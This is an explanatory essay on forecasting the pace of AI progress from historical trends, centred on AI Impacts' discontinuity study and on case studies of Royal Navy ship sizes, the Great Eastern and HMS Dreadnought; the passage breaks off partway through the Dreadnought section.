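# What the History of Ships, Aircraft and Weapons Says About the Pace of AI Progress

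## How past technologies are used to forecast AI

Technology forecasters project a technology's future from records of its past performance, such as how fast aircraft flew in each decade, how much the largest ship weighed, or how much energy a kilogram of explosive released. Over the last decade or so, some researchers have used the same records to forecast how artificial intelligence will improve. AI has only a short history of its own, so they study how older technologies improved and whether the gains came in small steps or in leaps.

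AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* tracks the largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. For most of that time, each new record holder was only modestly bigger than the last. This history can't settle whether AI will leap from mediocre to far beyond human ability in a single project. But if leaps turned out to be rare in ships, bridges, rifles and particle accelerators, a forecaster would want a good reason to expect one in AI.

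### Smooth growth and sudden jumps

In the smooth model of AI progress, ability grows in many modest steps, so weaker versions precede each powerful system. In the jump model, a few large steps account for most of the change that matters, and these steps are hard to predict from the systems that came just before them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for the smooth model in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, so somebody will build a slightly worse artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) before anyone builds the finished one. Since even the worse version would transform the world, he concluded that the transformation will begin before the finished version arrives.

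Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the second half of that argument in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that precursors nearly always exist, but denied that their effects are proportional to how much of the necessary technology they have. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not machines that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added few new ideas to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Yudkowsky thought a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have much less than 10% of the effect.

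Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual matters in practice to people planning for it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links large jumps to scenarios in which one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or in which a single decision to deploy a system matters enormously. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the more gradual the change, the less preparation depends on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more it depends on being able to steer governments and companies while the change happens. The essay also relays a warning from Yudkowsky, directly relevant to historical evidence, that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once somebody knows which quantity to plot, and still surprise the people living through it.

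Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts a measure well above the level its past trend would have reached by that date. A bank balance that doubles every month grows very fast but has no discontinuities, because each month's figure is what the earlier trend would lead one to expect.

Researchers call the transition from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence "takeoff", but they use "slow takeoff" in two senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classed takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean smooth progress, which could be over within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that if both takeoffs are drawn on one graph,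 ending at the same date, the "slow" line lies above the "fast" line throughout, because AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this graph fixes the date at which superintelligence comes within reach, whereas people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect its large effects to be further in the future.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test that people could use afterwards to check which side of the disagreement was right. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He suggested the same comparison for other pairs of periods, such as eight years and two.

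The idea is that intermediate AI should measurably raise economic growth. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows 100%. The world economy has been growing about 3% a year. If powerful AI arrived with no useful precursors, growth could jump from 3% to 100% or more without the economy first doubling over four years.

An economy can pass the test while accelerating faster than the word "slow" implies. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 for simplicity, and AI output rises from roughly 4 to 11, 33, 100 and 300, the whole economy grows by about 7% in the first year, 20% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Over the four years before that final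 doubling, total output rises from 101 to 200, and any ordinary growth in human output would carry it past a full doubling. So this economy passes, although its annual growth rate rises from 7% to an unprecedented 100% in only three years.

Yudkowsky objected to using economic output as the measure of AI progress. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at perhaps 5% a year, with no intermediate boom, until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He also argued that what a technology can do may not show up in output. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. If so, ability could improve steadily for years while output hardly changed. An output test would miss that improvement, so a failed test would not by itself prove that ability had jumped.

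Other researchers have therefore tried different measures. Tom Davidson, whose model the Astral Codex Ten essay describes, estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of jobs and AI that could automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, prefers to measure how fast physical technology advances. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She argues that this question still underlies most disagreement about AI risk, even among people who now agree that AGI is close. She also notes that modellers still use world output, Christiano's measure.

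Anyone can run his test on historical data. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many years or fewer. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Even the industrial revolution counts as slow by this measure. But the estimates for the early millennia are sparse, and two possible cases from one data series are a weak basis for a forecast. Records of particular technologies offer many more cases.

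### The AI Impacts investigation

AI Impacts was already gathering such records when Christiano wrote. Its project page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), explains that the group wanted to know whether AI would improve discontinuously on the way to human-level ability, a question on which people in the field disagreed. The frequency of jumps in other technologies could serve as a starting estimate, which evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower. The group also hoped to learn whether any feature of a technology, such as how far its progress depends on new concepts, predicts where jumps occur.

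AI Impacts deliberately looked for sudden jumps in technological progress, asking for examples on Facebook and Quora and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports around ninety suggestions. As of December 2019, the team had not examined, or had not finished examining, about fifty of them.

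Lead author Katja Grace reported the findings in April 2020 in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which counts 37 trends. The project page lists 38, in about 21 areas. Many concern transport and weapons: ship size, flight airspeed, land speed records, the altitude reached by man-made objects, the firing rate of guns, the power of explosives, and the time that passengers, messages and bombs took to cross the Atlantic. Others include bridge spans, book production, cotton gins, deaths from syphilis, superconductors and building heights. Two concern AI itself, chess programs and image recognition.

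Judging whether a technology was a leap in some area requires choosing a specific measure. Someone who thinks the cotton gin was a leap could mean cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, the price of cotton or the number of injuries to workers, and the gin might have been a leap in one of these and unremarkable in another. AI Impacts generally chose measures for which it could find data and which people had some reason to care about. It left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

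AI Impacts says it aimed to learn how easy it is to find large jumps and in what circumstances they occur. It did not draw a random sample of technologies, so its frequencies are probably too high, and it offers them as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose because the team examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would lower the frequencies.

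For each measure, the researchers built a record series containing only the data points that beat every earlier one. For warships, they took a list of large Royal Navy ships and kept only those bigger than every earlier ship on it. Where sources disagreed, they used the highest figure they were confident had been reached. If a machine in 1909 had reached somewhere between 10 and 12 units, they entered 10. This makes that machine's advance look smaller and the next one look larger, and they might add a note where the difference mattered. If they knew only that an improvement had come between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015.

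Many apparent jumps come from sparse or noisy data. When a trend consists of four scattered points, the next one is hard to predict, so a fifth point far from the line is not very surprising. The project therefore separates out robust discontinuities, which lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Grace made these judgements herself and published them in a spreadsheet. She required a larger jump when the trend was more ambiguous, but the methodology sets no numerical cut-off, and another judge could have classified some jumps differently. Grace expected more work to change many details but not the broad findings.

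### Measuring a jump in years

A metre of extra bridge span and a degree of extra temperature in a superconductor have no common scale. AI Impacts supplied one by expressing every advance in years: how long would the earlier trend have taken to deliver the same gain? From that number the researchers subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record. AI Impacts gives the rule in words. For an exponential trend, one that grows by a constant percentage a year, it comes to:

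size in years = ln(new / old) / g − years elapsed

Here "old" is the previous record, "new" is the record under test, ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the earlier yearly growth rate, also in logarithmic terms (for rates of a few percent this is almost the same as the ordinary percentage). For a linear trend, which gains a fixed amount r each year, the rule is:

size in years = (new − old) / r − years elapsed

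AI Impacts illustrates the linear case with a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

An invented example about cranes shows how the exponential calculation works and how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose the strongest crane lifted 50 tonnes in 1850 and 100 tonnes in 1900. If growth was exponential, lifting power doubled in 50 years, so g is ln 2 / 50, or about 1.4% a year. In 1910 a new crane lifts 400 tonnes. That is two more doublings, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took ten, so the jump is 90 years. If growth was instead linear, at one tonne a year, the extra 300 tonnes would have taken 300 years and the jump is 290 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to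 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so the same crane is a moderate discontinuity if the earlier trend was exponential and a large one if it was linear.

The researchers expected trends to be linear or exponential unless the data very clearly showed something else. They generally treated a curve that did not bend upwards as linear, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential. They generally did not look for better-fitting shapes such as hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. They calculated the growth rate as the average between the first and last points of the period they thought relevant.

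Sometimes an advance turns out to be the start of a lasting increase in the rate of progress rather than a one-time jump. The researchers did not assume such an increase after one surprising point, but after two in a row they generally began a new trend with the third point.

Because the rule subtracts the elapsed years, catching up with the earlier trend does not count as a discontinuity. If the cranes had not improved from 1900 to 1950 and had then reached 200 tonnes, they would have gained fifty years of progress after fifty years, a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start at zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress.

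Because the size of a jump is divided by g, the trend's growth rate, a sudden doubling is worth about 70 years of progress in a trend that grew at 1% a year but only a little over two years in one that grew at 35%. To reach the 100-year threshold for a large advance, a jump in the faster trend would have to multiply the measure by more than ten trillion. The threshold therefore picks out jumps in slow-moving technologies far more readily than in fast ones, whatever their effect on the world.

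### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. Every case belongs to many classes. A warship, for example, is a ship, a weapon, an expensive government purchase and a technology. AI could be grouped with other software, with other inventions that replaced human labour, or with technology in general. A broader class usually provides more examples, but they resemble AI less closely. AI Impacts used a broad class with no exact boundary, explaining that good data is too rare to measure how often jumps occur within a well-specified class. People also disagree about whether machines such as warships belong in any useful class with AI.

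The base rate is how often an event occurred within the reference class. AI Impacts first asks how likely a jump would be if one knew nothing about AGI except that it is a technology, and then asks whether any argument about AGI in particular justifies a different figure. The rate in the first step can be measured per trend or per year. Suppose forty trends were each followed for 200 years, and ten of them contained a single large jump. A quarter of the trends had a jump, but the trends cover 8,000 years between them, so the chance of a jump in any one trend in any one year was 1 in 800. A forecast of whether AI will jump within a particular decade needs a figure closer to the yearly one. Adding warships as a forty-first trend, if they had no large jump, would lower the share of trends with a jump from 25% to a little over 24%.

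## Sailing ships, ironclads and the Great Eastern

Between 1637 and 1876, the largest warship in Britain's Royal Navy grew from about 1,500 tons to almost 9,000. The navy took two centuries to double the size of its biggest ship, then only about twenty years to double it again. In 1858, a private company launched the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about six times as large as the navy's biggest. Grace lists it among only ten events in her team's data that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. But the ship represents a jump of more than 400 years or of 11, depending on the curve a researcher fits to the same naval records.

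### Why navies wanted bigger ships

In the older kind of sea battle, a mêlée, a small ship could pick an opponent of its own size or join others in attacking a larger one. By the 1660s navies had adopted the line of battle, in which two lines of ships fired at each other, usually for a long time, until one side surrendered. Each ship had to fight whichever ship lay opposite it, however powerful. According to AI Impacts, larger ships had an advantage under these tactics because they were harder to sink and could carry more guns. The largest class of British ships, called first-rates, carried about 100 guns each in the eighteenth century.

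Navies still had reason to build large warships after the arrival of steam engines and iron armour, because only heavy guns could break through heavy armour and only a big ship could carry them. Cost sometimes kept navies from building ships as large as their engineers could have managed. Warship size is a useful data series because demand for larger ships was fairly steady, so a change in the trend is less likely to reflect only a change in what navies wanted.

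### The record series

Most of the data is in builder's old measurement, which the British worked out from a ship's length and width. Naval Marine Archive's *Summary of yacht measurement rules up to 1933* gives the 1773 version of the rule:

tons = (L − 0.6B) × B × 0.5B / 94

L is the length in feet, taken along the keel, and B is the breadth. The rule uses half the breadth in place of the ship's actual depth and ignores the upper works, so two ships of equal tonnage could differ greatly in firepower. James's *Naval history of Great Britain* compares the *Blenheim*, of 1,827 tons and 98 guns, with the *Triumph*, built three years later, of 1,825 tons and 74 guns. Displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, is a better guide to size, but few people recorded it until late in the period, and some of the figures are estimates. AI Impacts took both sets of numbers from a table by Wikipedia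 contributors and checked only some of them.

The series contains 25 record-breakers, starting with *Sovereign of the Seas*, which measured 1,522 tons in 1637. Some beat the previous record only narrowly, such as *Nelson* in 1814, which was larger by a single ton. AI Impacts treated tonnage as growing linearly up to 1804 and exponentially afterwards, then calculated the size of each jump in years by its usual rule. The table shows the jumps from 1795 onwards.

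| Year | Ship | Tonnage (builder's old measurement) | Size in years | Displacement (tons) | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1795 | *Ville de Paris* | 2,351 | 31 | – | – |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 25 | 4,200 | 17 |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 41 | 5,100 | 35 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 41 | 5,829 | 25 |
| 1859 | *Victoria* | 4,116 | 12 | 7,000 | 30 |
| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 77 | 9,180 | 59 |
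| 1863 | *Minotaur* | 6,643 | 13 | 10,690 | 23 |
| 1876 | *Inflexible* | 8,946 | 33 | – | – |

Three earlier tonnage jumps, in 1701, 1756 and 1762, were smaller, each equal to 10 to 13 years of progress. *Warrior* made the largest jump on both measures, but no warship's jump reached the 100 years that count as a large discontinuity. Grace judged only *Warrior*'s jump robust. The others are hard to distinguish from the series' ordinary unevenness, since one record stood for 21 years and another for only one.

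These figures contain some errors. AI Impacts counts eleven tonnage jumps of more than ten years in one place and ten in another, probably because the jump for *Britannia* (1762) is 9.6 years, which rounds to ten but does not exceed it. AI Impacts also dates *Inflexible* to 1867, probably by swapping two digits of 1876. The 33-year jump is correct for 1876, but a launch in 1867 would make it 42 years. The 7,000-ton displacement listed under *Victoria* with the date 1860 probably belongs to *Howe*, a ship of the same class from that year. AI Impacts lists six displacement jumps, while Grace counts eight, apparently because she includes *Victory* (1765) and *Inflexible*. None of these corrections would give a warship a jump of more than 100 years.

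### What made the warships jump

AI Impacts looked briefly for causes and found no dramatically new technology in *Ville de Paris*, *Hibernia* or *Queen*. The navy seems simply to have ordered a larger ship of a familiar kind. This produced a sizeable discontinuity because tonnage had been growing at only about 0.3% a year. *Queen* was just 15% bigger than the previous record holder, but that equalled 48 years of growth at the earlier rate, and only seven years had passed since the previous record.

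The jump to *Duke of Wellington* was as large as the jump to *Queen*, but this one involved a new technology, the screw propeller. The navy had used steam in smaller ships for three decades, but on a ship of the line the enormous boxes that housed paddle wheels would have taken up much of the space for guns. The screw, which sits under the stern, solved this problem in the 1840s. In December 1851 the navy announced a crash programme to build a steam-driven battle fleet, and the following month shipwrights cut the unfinished *Duke of Wellington* apart in two places, lengthened it by 30 feet and fitted it with a screw.

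The tonnage rule lets us estimate how much of the jump came from those 30 feet. On a ship 60 feet wide, about the maximum for wooden battleships, 30 extra feet add roughly 570 tons. *Duke of Wellington* exceeded *Queen* by 655 tons. If it was about 60 feet wide, then without the lengthening it would have beaten *Queen*'s thirteen-year-old record by only about 80 tons and been slightly behind the trend.

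*Warrior* could be 420 feet long because its hull was iron. Wooden ships were by then close to their structural limit, and even the biggest wooden battleships were no longer than about 340 feet. In 1858 Britain built two wooden frigates, *Mersey* and *Orlando*, that came within a few feet of that length, and the strain of their length and heavy machinery opened their seams. *Orlando* showed signs of structural failure after a voyage to the United States in 1863, and the navy scrapped it in 1871. The wooden battleships of the *Victoria* class needed internal iron straps to hold them together. Britain built *Warrior*, which also had armour, in answer to the French *Gloire* of 1859, which had armour over a wooden hull.

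Builder's old measurement might have exaggerated this jump, because steamships were longer for their width than sailing ships. AI Impacts therefore collected displacement figures for the decade around the jump and still found it. A short search of other navies found no earlier ship that would have removed the jump.

But iron was new only to British battleships. Brunel's passenger steamer *Great Britain*, launched in 1843 with an iron hull and a screw propeller, measured 3,443 tons, more than *Queen*. The iron liner *Persia*, launched in 1855, was slightly bigger than the navy's largest ship. So *Warrior*'s leap was partly the navy catching up with a method that merchant shipbuilders had used for seventeen years. *Warrior* would not have been a record in a list of all ships, because the *Great Eastern* was already afloat and nearly four times its size.

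The estimate that *Warrior* was 77 years ahead also depends on a very long baseline. It uses the record's average growth from 1637 to 1860, which was 0.46% a year. From 1832 to 1860 the record grew by 1.6% a year, and at that rate *Warrior* was only about 22 years ahead.

### The Great Eastern against the naval trend

The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long and 82 feet wide. AI Impacts had no long record of the size of civilian ships, so it measured this one against the naval trend. It justifies this by arguing that the record for all ships can never be lower than the record for one navy. In 1637 the largest ship in the world was at least as big as *Sovereign of the Seas*. In 1855 it was apparently *Persia*, at about 4,000 tons. The record for all ships therefore grew by at most about 0.44% a year on average between those dates.

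The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons and *Duke of Wellington* 3,759, a ratio of 6.1, whose natural logarithm is 1.81. AI Impacts puts the jump at 416 years. Adding back the six years between the two ships gives 422 years of progress. Dividing 1.81 by 422 gives an implied trend of only 0.43% a year.

The underlying data confirm that rate, though AI Impacts in fact took a slightly later and larger ship, *Marlborough* (3,853 tons, 1855), as the previous record:

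growth rate = ln(3,853 / 1,522) / 218 years = 0.426% a year

gain = ln(22,990 / 3,853) = 1.786

size in years = 1.786 / 0.00426 − 3 = 416

The answer would be about 425 years with *Duke of Wellington* as the previous record, and about 390 with *Persia*. AI Impacts gets 407 years for displacement, where the *Great Eastern*'s 32,160 tons compare with 6,065 for the navy's largest ship.

The tonnage figure is probably too high. AI Impacts calculated it from the ship's full length of 692 feet, but the rule uses length along the keel. Using full length for *Warrior* gives about 6,890 tons, 14% above the 6,039 in the naval data. If the *Great Eastern*'s figure is too high by the same proportion, the jump falls to about 385 years.

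A bigger and less certain exception is the American clipper *Great Republic* of 1853, built at 4,555 register tons, the measure used for merchant ships. The *Great Eastern*, at 18,915 register tons, was only about four times as large. Even a factor of four equals more than 300 years of growth on the long naval trend.

These answers are all in the hundreds of years because, at 0.43% a year, the largest ship doubles in size only every 163 years. A forecaster in 1855 might reasonably have given more weight to recent decades. From 1832 to 1855 the naval record had grown by 1.56% a year, and on that trend the *Great Eastern* arrived about 112 years early, which is still just enough to count as a large discontinuity.

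### A curve that reaches infinity

An exponential curve fits the naval record badly, since it doubles at regular intervals and the navy's ships did not. AI Impacts noticed that if one takes 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage, the points fall roughly on a straight line. That line corresponds to a hyperbola:

tonnage = (c × year + d)^(−1/3)

The constant c is negative, so the quantity in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. On this data, it reaches zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. Until then, each doubling takes one-eighth as long as the last. If the curve starts at *Sovereign of the Seas* in 1637, it doubles by about 1840, again by 1865 and again by 1868. The real ships were close to the first two doublings. *Queen* had twice the tonnage of *Sovereign of the Seas* in 1839, and *Warrior* had almost twice the tonnage of *Queen* in 1860.

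No naval jump exceeds ten years when measured against this curve. *Queen*'s jump falls from 41 years to 8, and *Duke of Wellington*'s from 41 years to slightly below zero. AI Impacts gives the largest remaining jump as nine years, for *Warrior*, although its own tonnage figures give a result closer to seven.

The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks too. In units of 10⁻¹¹, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage fell from 28.4 in 1637 to 1.75 in 1855, an average of 0.122 a year. At that rate it would reach zero, which corresponds to infinite tonnage, 14.3 years later, in 1869. The *Great Eastern* brought it down to 0.008. That is about 14.3 years of progress in three years, a jump of 11 years. An infinitely large ship would also have been a jump of 11 years, the maximum on this curve. For displacement the maximum was 13 years, and the *Great Eastern* reached that as well.

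The next table compares several curves drawn through the naval tonnages up to 1855. The results of 416 and 11 years are from AI Impacts, and the others are simple arithmetic on its data.

| Curve | *Great Eastern*'s size in years | Date of infinite ships |
|---|---|---|
| Linear since 1637 | about 1,790 | never |
| Exponential since 1637 | 416 | never |
| Exponential since 1832 | about 112 | never |
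| Hyperbola without the cube | about 115 | 1997 |
| Hyperbola with the cube | 11 | 1869 |

AI Impacts used the cube because it made the points line up. Nothing about shipbuilding suggests a cube, and AI Impacts says it does not know why ship size should follow a hyperbola. A researcher who chooses the shape of a curve after seeing the data can usually find one that passes close to all the points, so few points will jump away from it. The lack of jumps in the ship data is therefore partly a result of choosing the curve this way.

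One way to test such a curve is to fit it only to the ships that existed at an earlier date. A forecaster in 1701 who used the cubed hyperbola would have expected infinite ships in about 1773. By 1737 the forecast would have moved to 1836, and from 1786 onwards it would have stayed between about 1850 and 1875.

The hyperbola partly succeeds in this test. Fitted only to the ships of 1637 and 1786, it gives about 3,190 tons for 1839, close to *Queen*'s actual 3,104, while an exponential through the same two ships gives about 2,470. Someone who had picked the right hyperbola in 1786 would have foreseen an acceleration that they would have missed with an exponential. But they would have had to pick it without the later ships that make it look natural, and by the 1860s they would have been badly wrong.

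The curve predicted that ships would become infinitely large in 1869, but *Inflexible*, which appeared in 1876, measured 8,946 tons. This method counts a discontinuity only when a ship is larger than the curve predicts, so a curve can fail this badly without showing any discontinuities.

AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential growth by default, which guards against choosing a curve to get a particular answer. But this default can also make a long acceleration appear in its tables as several separate jumps. That has probably happened with the warships from *Queen* onwards, which look more like a change in growth rate than a series of independent jumps. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, is about a century or more ahead of the naval trend on every curve in the table except the one that was about to rise to infinity.

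Grace finds it odd that somebody built an absurdly large ship within a decade or two of the date when the trend would have reached infinite size. She wonders whether Brunel knew of the trend, or whether the forces behind it pushed all shipbuilders to build ever larger ships until they hit some limit. She offers no evidence for either idea, and the ship's own history is enough to explain why it was built.

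### Brunel's ship and its missing passengers

In March 1852, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who had already built two record-breaking Atlantic steamers, sketched a much bigger ship in his diary. He wanted it to steam to Australia without stopping for coal, so it had to carry an enormous amount. He also expected one giant ship to need fewer crew than several smaller ships with the same total capacity.

Existing technology could meet the demand for size, though awkwardly. Brunel built the Great Eastern with a double hull made entirely of iron, divided by bulkheads that ran both along and across the ship. He did not believe that anyone could make a single propeller and shaft strong enough to drive so large a ship at the speed he wanted, so he gave it paddle wheels and sails as well as a propeller.

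The first attempt to launch the Great Eastern, in November 1857, failed, and it reached the water only at the end of January 1858. By then the cost of building and launching it had ruined the company that ordered it, and the ship lay unfinished until a new company bought it. Soon after it first put to sea in 1859, a steam explosion killed at least five of the crew and threw one of its funnels into the air.

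The ship was designed for the long voyage to the East, but the new owners put it on the Atlantic route because there was too little traffic to Asia and Australia to fill it. On its first crossing, in June 1860, it had room for 4,000 passengers but carried only 35 paying ones. AI Impacts notes that the owners had hoped to take in $700,000 from the American trip but took in $120,000. Running costs used up $72,000 of that, and the company was also paying $5,000 a day in interest.

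According to Grace, the ship's cargo holds were never full, and on the Atlantic it was slower than vessels already in service. Its size also made repairs difficult. When a rock tore open the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough to hold the ship. After years of losses, the owners sold it in 1864. It then laid telegraph cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866, and later served as a floating music hall and billboard in Liverpool until shipbreakers took it apart.

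Ship sizes before and after the *Great Eastern* help to separate what iron contributed from what Brunel contributed. Iron was necessary, since no wooden hull could have approached 692 feet, but it was not sufficient. Builders had been making large iron steamers since 1843, yet the biggest grew only from about 3,400 tons to 4,000 in the twelve years to *Persia*. The *Great Eastern* showed in 1858 that a hull of its size would hold together, and engines and materials were improving, but nobody built a longer ship until *Oceanic* in 1899. The *Great Eastern* held the record for tonnage until 1901 and for passenger capacity until 1913.

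If technology had limited the size of ships, competitors should have matched the Great Eastern within a few years. They took four decades, which suggests that shipowners could have had much bigger ships but did not want them. The size of the largest merchant ship therefore depended on what someone was willing to pay for, which was usually well below what engineers could build. It jumped when one engineer persuaded investors to pay for far more capacity than the traffic could fill. AI Impacts reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, attributing the jump to some combination of innovation and poor financial decisions.

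Grace remarks, half seriously, that discontinuities seem to cluster around Brunel, and she also credits him with *Warrior*, apparently by mistake. AI Impacts' study of ships connects *Warrior* with John Scott Russell, who built the *Great Eastern* with Brunel and argued inside the navy for iron warships during the 1850s. Some people have called *Warrior* a "Russell ship", though his part in the design is uncertain. Grace also describes *Warrior* as the earlier of the two ships and its jump as not robust, but it came two years after the *Great Eastern* and is on her own list of robust discontinuities. The two ships do share an advocate of iron hulls, so they are less independent as evidence than their separate entries in a list suggest.

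### Four hundred years or forty

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* separately examines the *Great Eastern*, using the lengths of passenger ships. It puts the discontinuity at about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure, mainly because the two measured different things. AI Impacts estimated how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce such a ship. Sempere counted the 41 years, from 1858 to 1899, that other builders took to exceed it.

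The two figures would agree only if ships had grown at the same rate before and after 1858. They grew much faster afterwards, so the *Great Eastern* was overtaken far sooner than the old trend implied. It stayed ahead for forty-one years, but that figure doesn't show how surprising the ship was to someone who knew only the earlier record, which is what size in years is meant to measure.

Measuring ships by length instead of tonnage makes little difference. The *Great Eastern* was about 1.74 times as long as *Persia*. A ship 1.74 times as large in every dimension has about 5.3 times the volume, and the *Great Eastern* also displaced 5.3 times as much as the largest warship. If ships keep roughly the same proportions, their length grows exponentially at a third of the rate of their volume, and a jump in length is also a third as big in logarithms, so the jump represents the same number of years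 of growth by either measure. The wait for a ship of greater tonnage was 43 years, almost the same as the wait for a longer one.

A backward-looking calculation can also give about 40 years if it uses passenger steamers instead of warships. The largest passenger steamer grew from 1,370 register tons in 1831 to 3,670 in 1857, or 3.8% a year. The *Great Eastern*, at 18,915 tons, was about 42 years ahead of that trend, a moderate discontinuity. The length of the same steamers grew from 160 feet to 354, and the *Great Eastern* was only about 21 years ahead of that trend.

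Both baselines are defensible. Ocean steamers were a new kind of ship in 1831 and much smaller than the largest warships, so part of their rapid growth was catching up and might not have continued once they drew level. The trend also rests on only seven record-breaking ships over 26 years. But a shipowner in the 1850s who wanted to predict the size of the next liner had good reason to look at recent liners rather than the warships of 1637. By that measure, the *Great Eastern* was a few decades early rather than four centuries early.

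Sempere says he used passenger ships because the most convenient list covered only those, though until the First World War the biggest ship was often a passenger ship. He checked the result against a list of large sailing vessels and found a similar pattern. He left out ancient ships because their sizes are poorly recorded. One of them, the *Thalamegos* of about 200 BC, was 115 metres long, more than half the length of the *Great Eastern*.

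He concludes from the ship's history that one person who explores boldly or ignores economic incentives can cause a decent-sized discontinuity. He warns against using the case to estimate how often this happens, since someone in a Facebook group had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was so surprising.

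## Battleships from 1906 to 1946

In December 1906, the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*. Navies soon called every battleship of the same general design a dreadnought and the older ones pre-dreadnoughts. *Dreadnought* was only modestly bigger than the battleships before it, but its guns and engines were very different. Historians still disagree about how much those differences mattered.

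### Dreadnought and the Lord Nelson class

*Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon*, the last British battleships of the older type, were being built at the same time as *Dreadnought*. Each had four guns with a calibre (barrel width) of 12 inches, the usual size for heavy guns of the period, and ten 9.2-inch guns. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its only other guns were 3-inch ones for driving off torpedo boats. The tonnages below are in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

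| Measure | *Lord Nelson* | *Dreadnought* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, normal load (tons) | 15,358 | 18,120 | +18% |
| Design speed (knots) | 18 | 21 | +17% |
| 12-inch guns | 4 | 10 | +150% |
| 12-inch guns that could fire to one side | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| Weight of one broadside (pounds) | 5,300 | 6,800 | +28% |
| Weight of shell per minute, to one side (pounds) | 14,400 | 13,600 | −6% |
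| Cost (millions of pounds) | 1.65 | 1.67 to 1.79 | +1% to +8% |
| Engines | piston | turbine | new type |

A broadside is everything a ship can fire to one side at once. A 12-inch shell weighed 850 pounds and a 9.2-inch shell 380, and *Lord Nelson* could aim five of its 9.2-inch guns to either side. These smaller guns fired up to four times a minute, twice as fast as the 12-inch guns, so at full rate the older ship fired a slightly greater weight of shell per minute.

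*Dreadnought* departed little from the smooth trend in battleship displacement. From *Warrior* in 1860 to *Lord Nelson*, British battleships grew by about 1.1% a year. At that rate, *Dreadnought*'s 18% increase equals about 15 years of growth, which barely makes it a moderate discontinuity. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the website Navy General Board in 2018, uses slightly different tonnages. His figures give an increase of only 12%, or just under 10 years of growth, which is too small to count as a discontinuity. He describes the ship as "very much on the curve" in size, speed and weight of broadside. He also points out that the increase was larger in 1889, when the *Royal Sovereign* class was 24% heavier than its predecessor *Nile*.

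*Dreadnought* was 17% faster than *Lord Nelson* but only 11% faster than the slightly older *Duncan* class, which could make 19 knots. The turbines may have mattered more for how long a ship could sustain its speed. John Abbatiello, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, explains that piston engines risked breaking down if run at full speed for long, whereas *Dreadnought* could steam at almost 21 knots continuously.

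The same forecaster would certainly have noticed the increase in heavy guns. Battleships had typically carried four since the 1890s, so the trend was flat, and the six extra guns are worth infinitely many years of progress by AI Impacts' linear rule. This is partly a flaw in the rule, because one extra gun would have produced the same answer.

### Why the guns mattered

Around 1900, improvements in gunnery were pushing the expected range of a battle out to about 6,000 yards. Navies also expected to have longer-range torpedoes soon, which gave ships another reason to keep their distance. At that range gunners had to watch where their shells splashed and correct their aim before firing again. On a ship with several sizes of gun, they could not easily tell which size had made which splash. The smaller guns also fired faster, so they either obscured the results of the heavy guns or had to wait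 for them. A ship with heavy guns of a single size could make better use of each shell, an advantage that the weight of shells fired per minute does not measure.

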